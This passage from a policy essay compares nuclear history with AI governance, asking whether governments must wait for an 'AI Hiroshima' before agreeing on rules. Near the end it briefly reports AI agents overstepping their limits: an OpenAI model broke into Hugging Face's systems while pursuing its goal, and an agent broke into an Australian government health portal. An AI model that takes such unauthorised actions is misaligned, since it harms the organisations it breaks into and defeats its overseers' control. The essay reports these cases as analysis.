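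The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened Americans, but very little radiation escaped and none threatened another country. The accident led to changes in American regulation but no treaty. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 safety convention. The United States, Russia and others opposed it, and in February 2015 governments settled for a declaration with no legal force.

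Governments have also reached agreements without an obvious disaster to prompt them. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, after their scientists had worked together there during an international research year. The treaty bans military bases, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, and lets any of the original parties inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union was refusing this kind of inspection at home, where it had secrets to protect, but accepted it in Antarctica.

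The founding of the IAEA is also doubtful evidence that shocks lead to agreements. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich argues that it is too simple to say Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. She points out that governments took more than a decade after the war to create the agency. Eisenhower, who proposed it in December 1953, also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and draw attention away from its military side.

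| Event | Harm | Who caused it | Who felt threatened | Draft beforehand? | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test, August 1949 | None | Soviet Union | United States and its allies | Yes, the 1946 plans | No agreement | – |
| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | One fisherman dead, hundreds of islanders exposed | United States | Anyone in the path of fallout | No | Partial test ban | 113 |
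| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A few military deaths | Both superpowers | Both, and their allies | Yes | Hotline; partial test ban | 8; 9 |
| Indian test, May 1974 | None | India, using foreign supplies | Exporters and India's neighbours | In part, an export list | Export guidelines | 20 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Very little radiation | American plant operator | Local residents | No | No treaty | – |
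| Chernobyl, April 1986 | About 30 early deaths, fallout over Europe | Soviet Union | Most of Europe | Yes, IAEA guidelines | Two conventions | 5 |
| Iraqi programme, found mid-1991 | None from the programme | Iraq | Neighbours and treaty members | For exports only | Wider export rules; Additional Protocol | About 10; about 70 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Mass evacuation | Tsunami and poor preparation | Countries with reactors, and their neighbours | No, but a Swiss text by 2013 | Declaration with no legal force | 47 |
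| Antarctic Treaty, December 1959 | No shock | – | – | Years of informal talks | Ban on explosions and bases, with inspection | – |
| Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | No shock | – | – | Yes, UN resolutions of 1963 | Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | – |

The longer gaps between shocks and agreements prove very little about whether one led to the other. Governments concluded at least twenty notable nuclear agreements between 1959 and 1997, or about one every two years. If these had come at random, the chance of at least one in the nine months after any given date would have been about a third, and within nine years one would have been almost certain. The nine-year gap after Bravo is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the case for a link is that people protested against fallout and the treaty then dealt with fallout. The evidence for Chernobyl is much stronger, because the conventions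 came within five months and addressed exactly what had gone wrong.

### What went with agreement

Governments agreed most readily when the same danger threatened every government whose consent was needed. Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not, probably mainly because only Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders. A war over Cuba could have killed both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The Soviet test of 1949, by contrast, made Americans less safe, but Stalin had good reason to think it made his own country safer.

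The successful agreements also left each superpower roughly where it already stood relative to the other, as the hotline and the partial test ban did. This did not require equal forces, since in 1962 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The countries that did lose something, such as buyers of nuclear equipment, usually had little say in the terms.

Most of the agreements had modest aims. None that closely followed a shock obliged a great power to give up its bombs or open its weapons plants to foreigners. Röhrlich similarly argues that governments built the whole system of nuclear controls from measures they could agree on rather than from the most foolproof ones. The main exception is the treaty of December 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their intermediate-range missiles and let inspectors watch. Mikhail Gorbachev said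 that Chernobyl had opened his eyes, but the missile talks had begun in 1981, and his arrival in power probably mattered more than the accident.

Agreements came faster when a draft already existed. The partial test ban, the Chernobyl conventions and the 1992 export rules all had one, while the Additional Protocol did not and took six years. But drafts also existed in 1949 without leading to an agreement, and Switzerland's draft did not help after Fukushima. Governments are also more likely to have a draft on a subject where they already nearly agree, so a draft may be as much a sign of coming agreement as a cause of it.

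Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, which tended to occur together, but they make the failure of the Baruch Plan look less surprising. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the plan's terms favoured the United States. The plan's aim was more ambitious than any in the table, and nobody had a detailed proposal ready when the bombs were dropped in 1945. Hiroshima may have created an opportunity for international control, but no nuclear shock has yet led to an agreement that ambitious.

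### The bomb nobody used again

The best argument that Hiroshima served as a warning is that no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although by one estimate states built about 125,000 warheads in the first seventy years of the nuclear age. This argument does not depend on treaties. If seeing the two ruined cities helped to prevent further nuclear attacks, the bombings may have achieved something even though international control failed.

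Some direct evidence for this comes from the week of the bombings. On 10 August 1945 Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped on Japan without his express permission. Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman had told the cabinet he found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible, and did not like killing "all those kids". Truman had known before Hiroshima that the bomb was immensely powerful, but his reluctance came after he had begun to learn what it had done. However, Japan had also offered to surrender on 10 August, on one condition.

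In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Thomas Schelling (2005), an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, said that the most spectacular event of the past half century was one that had not happened, the use of nuclear weapons in war. He did not think that fear of retaliation could explain this, because most of the cases he discussed involved enemies without nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, and the Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan without, as far as he knew, even discussing them.

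Schelling's explanation was that people had come to treat nuclear weapons as different in kind. Size was no longer the reason, since by the end of the 1950s engineers could make some of them smaller than the largest ordinary bombs. But everyone could recognise a rule against using any nuclear weapons. If a commander were allowed to use even a tiny one, nobody could say with confidence where the new limit would be. Opponents of the neutron bomb, which would kill people while doing less damage to buildings, therefore thought its relative mildness made it more dangerous, because it might tempt somebody to use a nuclear weapon.

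Some American leaders wanted to end the taboo on using nuclear weapons. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said in 1953 that they must somehow remove it, and in 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use the weapons on strictly military targets just as one would use a bullet. By September 1964, President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used nuclear weapons against another. Schelling was struck that Johnson counted the years, treating each one as an investment that a single use would destroy.

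Nina Tannenwald reached a similar conclusion from government records in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She compared American decisions about using nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945 and in the Korean, Vietnam and 1991 Gulf wars. She found no taboo in 1945. During the Korean War, officials considered using the bomb but worried about world opinion, among other things. By Vietnam, many of them thought using it was simply wrong, and in 1991 they hardly treated it as an option. She gives much of the credit to anti-nuclear campaigners and to governments without nuclear weapons, which kept condemning them at the United Nations.

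Other scholars, such as T. V. Paul, call the non-use of nuclear weapons a tradition rather than a taboo, one that governments maintain because each sees an advantage in everyone's restraint. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, think the two ideas are compatible. The difference matters for predicting behaviour, since a leader who is only protecting a useful precedent may abandon it when the stakes are high enough.

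It is uncertain how much of this tradition goes back to Hiroshima. Schelling subtitled his lecture "The Legacy of Hiroshima" and quoted the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who thought people were turning the event into something almost religious and found this very hopeful. But most of Schelling's evidence concerns the decades afterwards. He did not recall anyone in 1950 worrying that a nuclear attack in Korea would spoil a tradition of non-use, and the campaigners Tannenwald describes drew much of their support from the fear of fallout. Governments agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons, which few people had ever seen used, so an agreement does not always require a famous atrocity.

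The argument that Hiroshima discouraged later use of the bomb still has some force. Without Hiroshima, American generals in Korea would have had about 300 bombs and no pictures of what one did to a city, and someone might well have used several. That would fit Conant's case for using the bomb, and later events have not proved him wrong on this point.

### Would Americans approve of it now?

Polls suggest that Hiroshima left the public with a deep aversion to nuclear weapons. In January 2025, Battistelli and Farruggia surveyed 802 Italians, and 81 per cent said nuclear weapons were fundamentally different from other weapons and always wrong to use. In the United States, approval of the 1945 bombings fell from 85 per cent in August 1945 to 46 per cent in a 2015 poll, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

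But respondents faced no trade-off in those questions. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a mock news story in which terrorists were building a nuclear bomb in Syria and the president could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. Only about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike when the story gave both options the same chance of success, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Those who objected seemed mainly afraid of setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies. That is a sensible practical reason, but people who hold a taboo are supposed to object even without one.

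Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino then recreated the choice of 1945 in a mock story about a war with Iran. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Iran attacks an American ship and the ground war that follows stalls. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) notes that the attack killed 2,403 Americans, the number who died at Pearl Harbor, though the story did not mention the parallel. The president could march on Tehran and lose another 20,000 soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering.

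Each person saw one version of the bombing. Of those shown a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, 55.6 per cent preferred it to the invasion. The figure was 47.7 per cent for a nuclear strike that would kill two million, and 67 per cent for a conventional raid that would kill 100,000. The much-quoted figure of about 60 per cent comes from another question, which asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike anyway. Some of those who approved would have chosen the invasion themselves but were willing to support their president in a war.

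Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery suspected that the original experiment's design had pushed people towards choosing the bomb, so they repeated it with changes in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). When people could answer in their own words, most rejected both choices and wanted to negotiate, withdraw or attack military targets, according to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*. More than 80 per cent agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. Asking people about law or ethics first made them much less likely to support the strike.

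This criticism is fair, because real presidents usually have more than two options and hear from lawyers. But Sagan and Valentino were asking about the moment when the other options have run out, or when leaders tell the public so. Truman's officials described their choice in roughly those terms.

The largest recent test falls between the two. In autumn 2024, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues gave 2,957 Americans versions of the Iran story that varied the number of soldiers at risk (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 2026). When the story gave no figure for American losses, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50 per cent did. When the strike would kill two million civilians, the same change raised support less, from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. With 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth chose a nuclear strike.

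Those numbers are lower than the ones from 2015, even with twice as many American lives at stake. The aversion may have grown, but Slovic and colleagues used paid volunteers from an online panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so the two surveys are not strictly comparable. The pattern within the 2024 survey is more informative. People were reluctant, but their reluctance could be overcome, and the number of American soldiers who might die influenced them most.

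Support for using nuclear weapons is not limited to Americans. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a similar experiment in four countries in 2022. According to Battistelli and Farruggia, it found the French about as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons and the Israelis at least as willing. Schwartz (2024) tested the assumption, found in an American strategy paper of 1950, that foreigners would judge a nuclear attack more harshly than the attacker's own public. In experiments in the United States and India, people supported a nuclear attack by an allied or partner country no less than one by their own. Schwartz reported in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 per cent backed nuclear use by foreign countries, though none of the imaginary targets could strike back.

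The experiments are therefore evidence against a strong taboo among the public, but Schelling and Tannenwald were mainly explaining what governments did. Soldiers' views may matter more than voters' views. *US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran* (Carpenter, 2025) reports a July 2024 survey in which only about half of Americans with military training said they would obey an order to launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city, and over a third said they would refuse. People may behave differently under a real order. Public opinion had little to do with Truman's restraint in August 1945, since most Americans approved of the bombings.

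## Must AI governance wait for a comparable shock?

Yvette Cooper was British foreign secretary when she wrote *Britain’s place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026), an essay that the think tank Chatham House published on 6 July. She argued that governments should agree on rules for artificial intelligence before a disaster, citing Hiroshima as her example. She wrote that international agreement on nuclear technology came only after the world had seen "the terrifying power of the new technology" and asked what would happen if it fell into the wrong hands. GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules* quotes the passage at length, including her conclusion: "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act." According to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*, she wanted the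 United States and China to take part, though she expected Washington to step back from its old role as a global referee.

Cooper has the order of events right, because no governments had agreed to limit atomic weapons before August 1945. Britain and the United States had signed an atomic agreement at Quebec in 1943, but its main purpose was to build the bomb together. She leaves out how long the limits took. Governments set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission within six months of Hiroshima but then could not agree on a plan. The Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions on one uninhabited continent, came more than fourteen years after the bombing, and the partial test ban came after eighteen. By then people were also worried about fallout and the Cuban missile crisis.

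The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits Cooper's phrase about the wrong hands best, but governments did not sign it until July 1968. Americans had asked her question in 1945 and first answered it with secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain. The people who proposed international control that year were more ambitious and did not want any national government, including their own, to run the dangerous plants. The 1968 treaty was easier for the great powers to accept because it let the five countries that already had bombs keep them.

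The full history supports Cooper's conclusion better than her short version does. If the destruction of a city did not lead to a treaty for more than a decade, waiting for a disaster is a bad plan, even for someone who is sure one will come. The same history also gives little reason to assume that governments will respond properly once they have seen the danger.

### Will governments act without a disaster?

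Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of a leading AI company told him that governments would not step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell explains that the executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was that governments would do nothing and a much larger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe would follow. Russell had told NDTV much the same at an AI summit in India (*Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*).

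The remark is second-hand and anonymous, and it suits an executive to say that only governments can fix the problem, but there is a serious argument behind it. Russell describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone slow down but loses if it slows down alone. An executive who held back a product until it was safe would expect to be replaced by investors. That leaves governments, but a government that restricts a profitable industry loses political support immediately, while voters never see the disaster it prevents.

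The atomic record gives some support to the view that governance must wait for a shock, since Bush and Conant's proposal for worldwide inspection made no progress before Hiroshima. But the bomb was secret, so they could not campaign for the proposal publicly. AI companies sell their products to the public, and their critics can speak freely. *Warning shots* (2026), a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that people mostly fail to act on AI because they are not paying attention, and that campaigners can change this without anyone dying. Its author reports seeing concern grow for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026.

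Governments have also adopted some AI rules without waiting for a catastrophe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions the European Union's AI Act and an executive order on AI that President Biden signed and his successor's administration rescinded. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill in September 2024, although he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before protecting people. He objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical study of where AI systems were heading, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the next bill. He asked a group of experts for advice, they reported in June 2025, and he signed a narrower law that September.

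So governments do sometimes act first. The executive was talking about effective intervention, however, and he may still be right about that. California's law mainly makes companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither that law nor the European act gives an international body any power over the companies, which is the kind of sacrifice the planners of 1946 asked for.

His choice of Chernobyl weakens his argument. The two treaties that followed the accident covered only warnings and emergency help, and did not require anyone to close a reactor. If an AI disaster had similar results, governments would promise to tell each other about accidents. That would be useful, but it would not satisfy a chief executive who wants somebody to stop the race.

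The post from The Real AI is more hopeful. It notes that governments seem to have understood the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and predicts that politicians will take AI just as seriously once they realise it threatens their own lives. The post is right that governments understood the danger early. Roosevelt backed a bomb project in 1941 and Stalin restarted Soviet research in 1942, both based on calculations and intelligence reports. But they used that understanding to start building bombs, and when Bohr suggested talks on international control, Roosevelt and Churchill had him investigated.

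A commenter on the post doubted that abstract argument would move most people and suggested using vivid fictional scenarios in place of a real disaster. Philip Morrison tried something similar in 1946 with his essay about an atomic bomb falling on New York, but most people went on thinking about other things.

### What a shock might fail to change

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks even a real disaster would not do much good. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), he treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run. Early in 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to try to get governments to behave sensibly about biological risks, including by banning "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He thought this should be far easier than restraining AI, because only a handful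 of researchers wanted to do the work and public money often paid for it, whereas AI development has enormous commercial backing. After a pandemic that had killed tens of millions, he judged that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

Several readers objected that he was generalising from one case. One listed times governments had acted firmly, including the response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, the repair of computers before the year 2000, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. All but the first were meant to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened. The same reader thought it mattered whether the danger threatened the decision-makers personally, whether it arrived suddenly, and whether officials had a response ready. A reader in Britain had found it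 surprisingly easy to influence pandemic policy there.

Someone defending Soares replied that AI was a harder problem than anything on the list, so a government that had fixed its computers in 1999 had not shown that it could manage AI. The reply is partly convincing, but it also makes the COVID example less important, since on that view governments would probably fail anyway. Soares's verdict is also slightly out of date. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. The suspension came five years after the pandemic began and covered only US federal funding, and the dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory had much to do with it.

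Hiroshima is in some ways a better example for Soares than COVID. The American government took the bomb seriously, and some of its ablest officials spent months on a plan for international control, but they still failed. Soares attributes the failure over COVID to governments not being sane about the problem, but that explanation doesn't fit 1946 very well. The two sides trusted each other so little that each had understandable reasons to refuse the other's terms.

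*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this kind of trap with game theory. Rivals race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, and the loser gets close to nothing. Each player decides whether to race by comparing the leader's payoff with the follower's. A disaster hurts both alike, so its harm cancels out at the point where the two payoffs are equal. A warning shot that teaches everyone to expect a worse disaster therefore doesn't change the incentive to race.

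A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose two companies are racing. The winner gains 100 if there is no disaster, but has a 10 per cent chance of causing one, which would cost each company 500. On average, the winner can expect to gain 40 (90 in profit, less 50 for the risk of disaster) and the loser can expect to lose 50, so winning is better by 90. If a warning shot persuades both companies that a disaster would cost each of them 1,000, the winner can expect to lose 10 and the loser 100, so winning is still better by 90.

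The result is worse if each company trusts itself more than it trusts its rival. If each puts its own chance of causing a disaster at 5 per cent and its rival's at 15, the same warning shot raises the advantage of winning from 145 to 195. The paper also concludes that a warning shot will speed up the race among players who think their own system is safer. It expects a shock to help only if the shock is bad enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by making developers pay for the damage.

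The model is still consistent with the enabling claim. In the earlier example with equal risks, if each company has an even chance of winning, its expected loss from a race rises from 5 before the warning shot to 55 afterwards. A binding agreement not to race therefore becomes eleven times as valuable, even though neither company has any more reason to stop alone. Roughly the same thing happened after 1945. The bombings may have made a treaty look more worthwhile, but they did not make it easier to check whether Stalin was keeping to one.

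A shock can also persuade people to speed up. *Warning shots* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Most Americans had been only vaguely aware of Soviet scientific progress until the satellite made them feel it. Congress greatly increased education funding within a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled from its level before the launch. The essay supports more caution about AI but acknowledges that a frightening event could just as easily help those who want to beat China.

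The Soviet atomic programme is an even closer example, since Stalin reorganised it two weeks after Hiroshima. Americans mostly saw the bombing as a victory. The two publics and governments drew different conclusions from it, though they did not disagree about what had happened to the city.

Experiments have so far shown little about how people would respond to an AI disaster. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot study of 42 people from an online discussion group. About half of them read about an imaginary national crisis caused by AI before estimating how likely the United States and China were to take four cooperative steps. The title indicates that reading the scenario may have raised their estimates, but the group was tiny and unusual, and its members were predicting what governments would do, not what they themselves would support. The survey in *Governing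 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between proposals with different aims, public or private regulators, and national or international rules, but it did not vary whether a disaster had happened. Nobody seems to have run an AI equivalent of the Iran experiments, with a large sample and a scenario in which restraint has realistic drawbacks.

### Waiting for an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, thinks people are waiting for a signal that will never come. He begins *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky argues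 that people do not want to look panicky, so each stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Smoke is less effective at getting people out, even though it is better evidence of a fire. He expects AI to provide only signs like smoke, because the meaning of each new achievement is "always going to be arguable". Experts are little help, since they tend to judge how far away an invention is by how hard their own work feels. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one.

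Yudkowsky's theory of alarms fits August 1945 very well, although he is writing about the arrival of a technology rather than a disaster. He notes that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Bohr and Franck had been warning of the danger for months. The bombing acted as the kind of alarm he describes, suddenly allowing officials who had put off the subject to discuss it in public.

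The events that followed are harder to fit into the theory. People who hear a fire alarm all want to leave the building, and they lose little by going. The Soviet and American governments each thought, for reasons unrelated to embarrassment, that it might be safer to build more bombs.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace 2021) cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though a real fire alarm was ringing. It also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly been unwilling to leave their meals. In her view, people usually come to accept a danger as evidence accumulates and a few of them risk looking silly by speaking early, and embarrassment slows this process but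 doesn't stop it. A commenter on the essay replied that Yudkowsky would probably agree that alarms are rare, and that their rarity is the problem, since somebody has to pay to install an alarm and for most dangers nobody has.

Events since then support Grace's view on embarrassment. In the podcast interview that Gardels quotes, Russell said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did. There is little reason to be embarrassed about expressing a fear that the heads of the companies express themselves. But the companies were still racing, so losing the embarrassment has not been enough to stop the race.

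*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* suggests why the same event moves one person and not another. Its author took the arrival of ChatGPT as a warning shot, but only after years of working out what a talking computer would imply. Other possible warnings had failed because even the experts disagreed about what was happening. Prior thinking also shaped the American cabinet debate of September 1945. Stimson had been thinking about international inspection since the spring and saw the bomb as a reason for it, while Vinson had been thinking about the navy that America scrapped between the wars.

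### Should rules follow evidence?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are wary of strict rules based on disasters that have not happened. They expect AI, like electricity and the internet, to change the economy over decades. They call the risk that AI might catastrophically turn against its makers speculative, because further research could show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. That figure reflected imperfect measurements, and better ones settled the question.

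They also argue, on political grounds, that a government restricting people's freedom should give reasons those people could accept, and that forecasts of an AI catastrophe vary too widely to supply them. Early rules may also be poorly targeted. For example, a law that treats every use of AI in insurance as high-risk would cover a program that only reads scanned forms. By contrast, after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators knew what had gone wrong and introduced new curbs on trading.

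Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare before any harm from AI occurs, so that the damage is smaller when it does. Under this approach, which they call resilience, governments would fund research on risks, require companies to report failures, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences against cyberattacks. These measures would be worthwhile even if the more frightening forecasts were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think too many organisations already know how to build it and that relying on a few models would make any failure worse.

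Narayanan and Kapoor think the right comparison for AI accidents is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. There was an arms race in bombs but none in reactors, because a country with unsafe reactors mostly harmed itself and its own public objected. They exclude military AI and cyberattacks on other countries from this argument.

Chernobyl is an awkward case for them because its fallout crossed borders. Still, reactors do support their general approach. Regulators could learn from Three Mile Island because it did little damage and killed no one. The atomic bomb did not allow this kind of learning. The only resilience measure Franck's committee could suggest was to scatter American industry and city populations.

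Whether it is safe to wait for evidence before making rules therefore depends on how much harm the first serious failure does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that harm to be limited, because a system that misread its instructions would fail in unimportant jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. That was reasonable in 2025, but it seems less so after July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, while pursuing its goal.

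### Harm that experts can foresee

Bommasani and colleagues accept that policy should follow evidence, but they count more than observed harm as evidence. They write that nobody had to "observe a nuclear weapon explode" to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. Theory, simulation, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave and the history of other industries can all show a danger before it hurts anyone. Their examples include tobacco and oil companies, which had early evidence of the harm their products caused and kept it from the public. When companies do this, a government may be waiting for proof that already exists.

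They also borrow the term "evidence dilemma" from an international report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes a dilemma for policymakers. If they act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence and AI improves in a sudden leap, it may be too late to act.

The nuclear comparison is sound but limited. Bush, Conant and Franck's committee all foresaw in 1944 and 1945 that nuclear bombs would threaten American cities and that the Soviet Union could build its own within a few years. Weapons scientists sometimes miscalculated badly, as they did with Castle Bravo, but the main prediction did not depend on precise numbers.

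Atomic physicists had an advantage over AI researchers because they mostly agreed. Anyone who accepted the equations could work out roughly what a bomb would do. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts interpret the evidence on AI-assisted weapons and loss of control very differently, with some expecting large-scale harm within months and others not for decades. A correct prediction can still fail to persuade a legislature if equally qualified people reject it.

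The bigger difficulty is that foresight did not lead to control even when the experts agreed. By June 1945 Stimson had told Truman about both the danger and a possible system of inspection, and Truman put off the decision. The California report shows that officials can know enough to act. Conant doubted that they would act and thought the public had to see the bomb used.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that companies disclose more about their models, that outsiders test them, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that someone collect reports of harm. These measures are less drastic than international control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of them too, and Narayanan reviewed a draft of the Bommasani report. The two groups differ over how seriously to take predicted disasters, but a government could adopt most of their shared recommendations now. The disagreement starts to matter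 when someone proposes to license or halt the development of a model that has not yet caused harm.

### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

Hiroshima was a deliberate attack, and the government that carried it out thought it had succeeded. An AI disaster might well be an accident that nobody would defend. An accident should make agreement easier, because other governments would have less reason to see it as a threat aimed at them, as Stalin apparently saw the bombing. However, GMX reports that Cooper's worries include hostile states, state-backed criminals, and terrorists. If one of them used AI in a deadly attack, the victims would probably want retaliation and better weapons before a treaty with the attacker.

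In 1945 the United States government owned every atomic bomb and every factory that could make one. Truman could offer to give them up, and the offer looked like coercion partly because only he could make it. Private companies in several countries are developing advanced AI, and no president can promise to hand over the technology on behalf of all of them. But no country would be disarming alone. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that two countries of roughly equal strength might have reached an agreement in 1946, and the United States and China are closer to equal in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons.

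AI also makes money. Governments in the 1940s hoped for cheap atomic power, but nobody was earning a living from bombs. Under Soares's post, one commenter quoted Yudkowsky's remark that nuclear bombs did not produce "streams of gold" that became deadly at some unpredictable setting. Yudkowsky added that the bomb was easier to control because uranium is not found everywhere, whereas programmers can keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers. He saw the narrow supply chain for AI training processors as one possible substitute for the uranium mines.

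The danger from AI may also be more evenly shared than the danger from atomic bombs. A country could control its own bombs, so Stalin could reasonably feel safer with them. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in a Royal United Services Institute commentary (2026) that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that no one can control. He thinks all governments could therefore agree in principle to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bohr hoped for something similar when he wrote of a danger that no nation could escape alone. Browne's case is stronger than Bohr's, provided that governments believe they could not control such a system themselves. If each believes that only its rivals would lose control, they face the same race that the game theorists describe.

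Nobody had to investigate what destroyed Hiroshima, because the American president announced it the same day. The cause of an AI disaster could be much less clear. If a power grid failed, people might blame the model, the engineer who connected it to the grid, a foreign hacker or old equipment. The company with the best records would also have the most to lose by releasing them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare cars with social media. Investigators can usually trace the fault in a car crash, and the manufacturer suffers for it, but researchers still argue about what social media has done to its users. The Effective Altruism Forum essay adds that people now get their news from such different sources that they may not agree that a warning has occurred.

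The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is the time available to respond. Hiroshima could serve as a warning because bombs were scarce and slow to make, so governments had time to negotiate, though they wasted it. An AI system is software, which its developer or a thief can copy quickly. The post from The Real AI warns that a single incident could kill everyone, and that a smaller one is far from guaranteed to come first. Browne similarly says that people have been lucky with nuclear weapons and cannot count on being lucky again. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this outcome is speculative. But Hiroshima cannot show that they are right, because nobody would be left to study a first disaster that killed everyone.

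Some researchers would prefer to stage the warning. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how they might set up controlled scenarios that persuade people as a disaster would, much as Franck's committee wanted to do on a barren island. AI developers have an easier task in one respect, since they can repeat a test cheaply and let foreign experts run it themselves. But a system that misbehaves in a laboratory has harmed nobody, so anyone who prefers not to worry can dismiss the test as artificial. A similar problem spoiled the first explosion at Bikini, where Alexandrov looked at the cloud and shrugged.

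## What have the AI alarms of 2026 changed so far?

During 2026 AI companies disclosed several dangerous things their models could do or had done. None is known to have killed anyone, but governments reacted to at least three. In April Anthropic held back a model because it was so good at hacking. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government health portal. On 5 December the two companies announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

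### Mythos and the order of 2 June

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the programme's cost at more than $100 million.

The danger was real, though some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe followed its launch.

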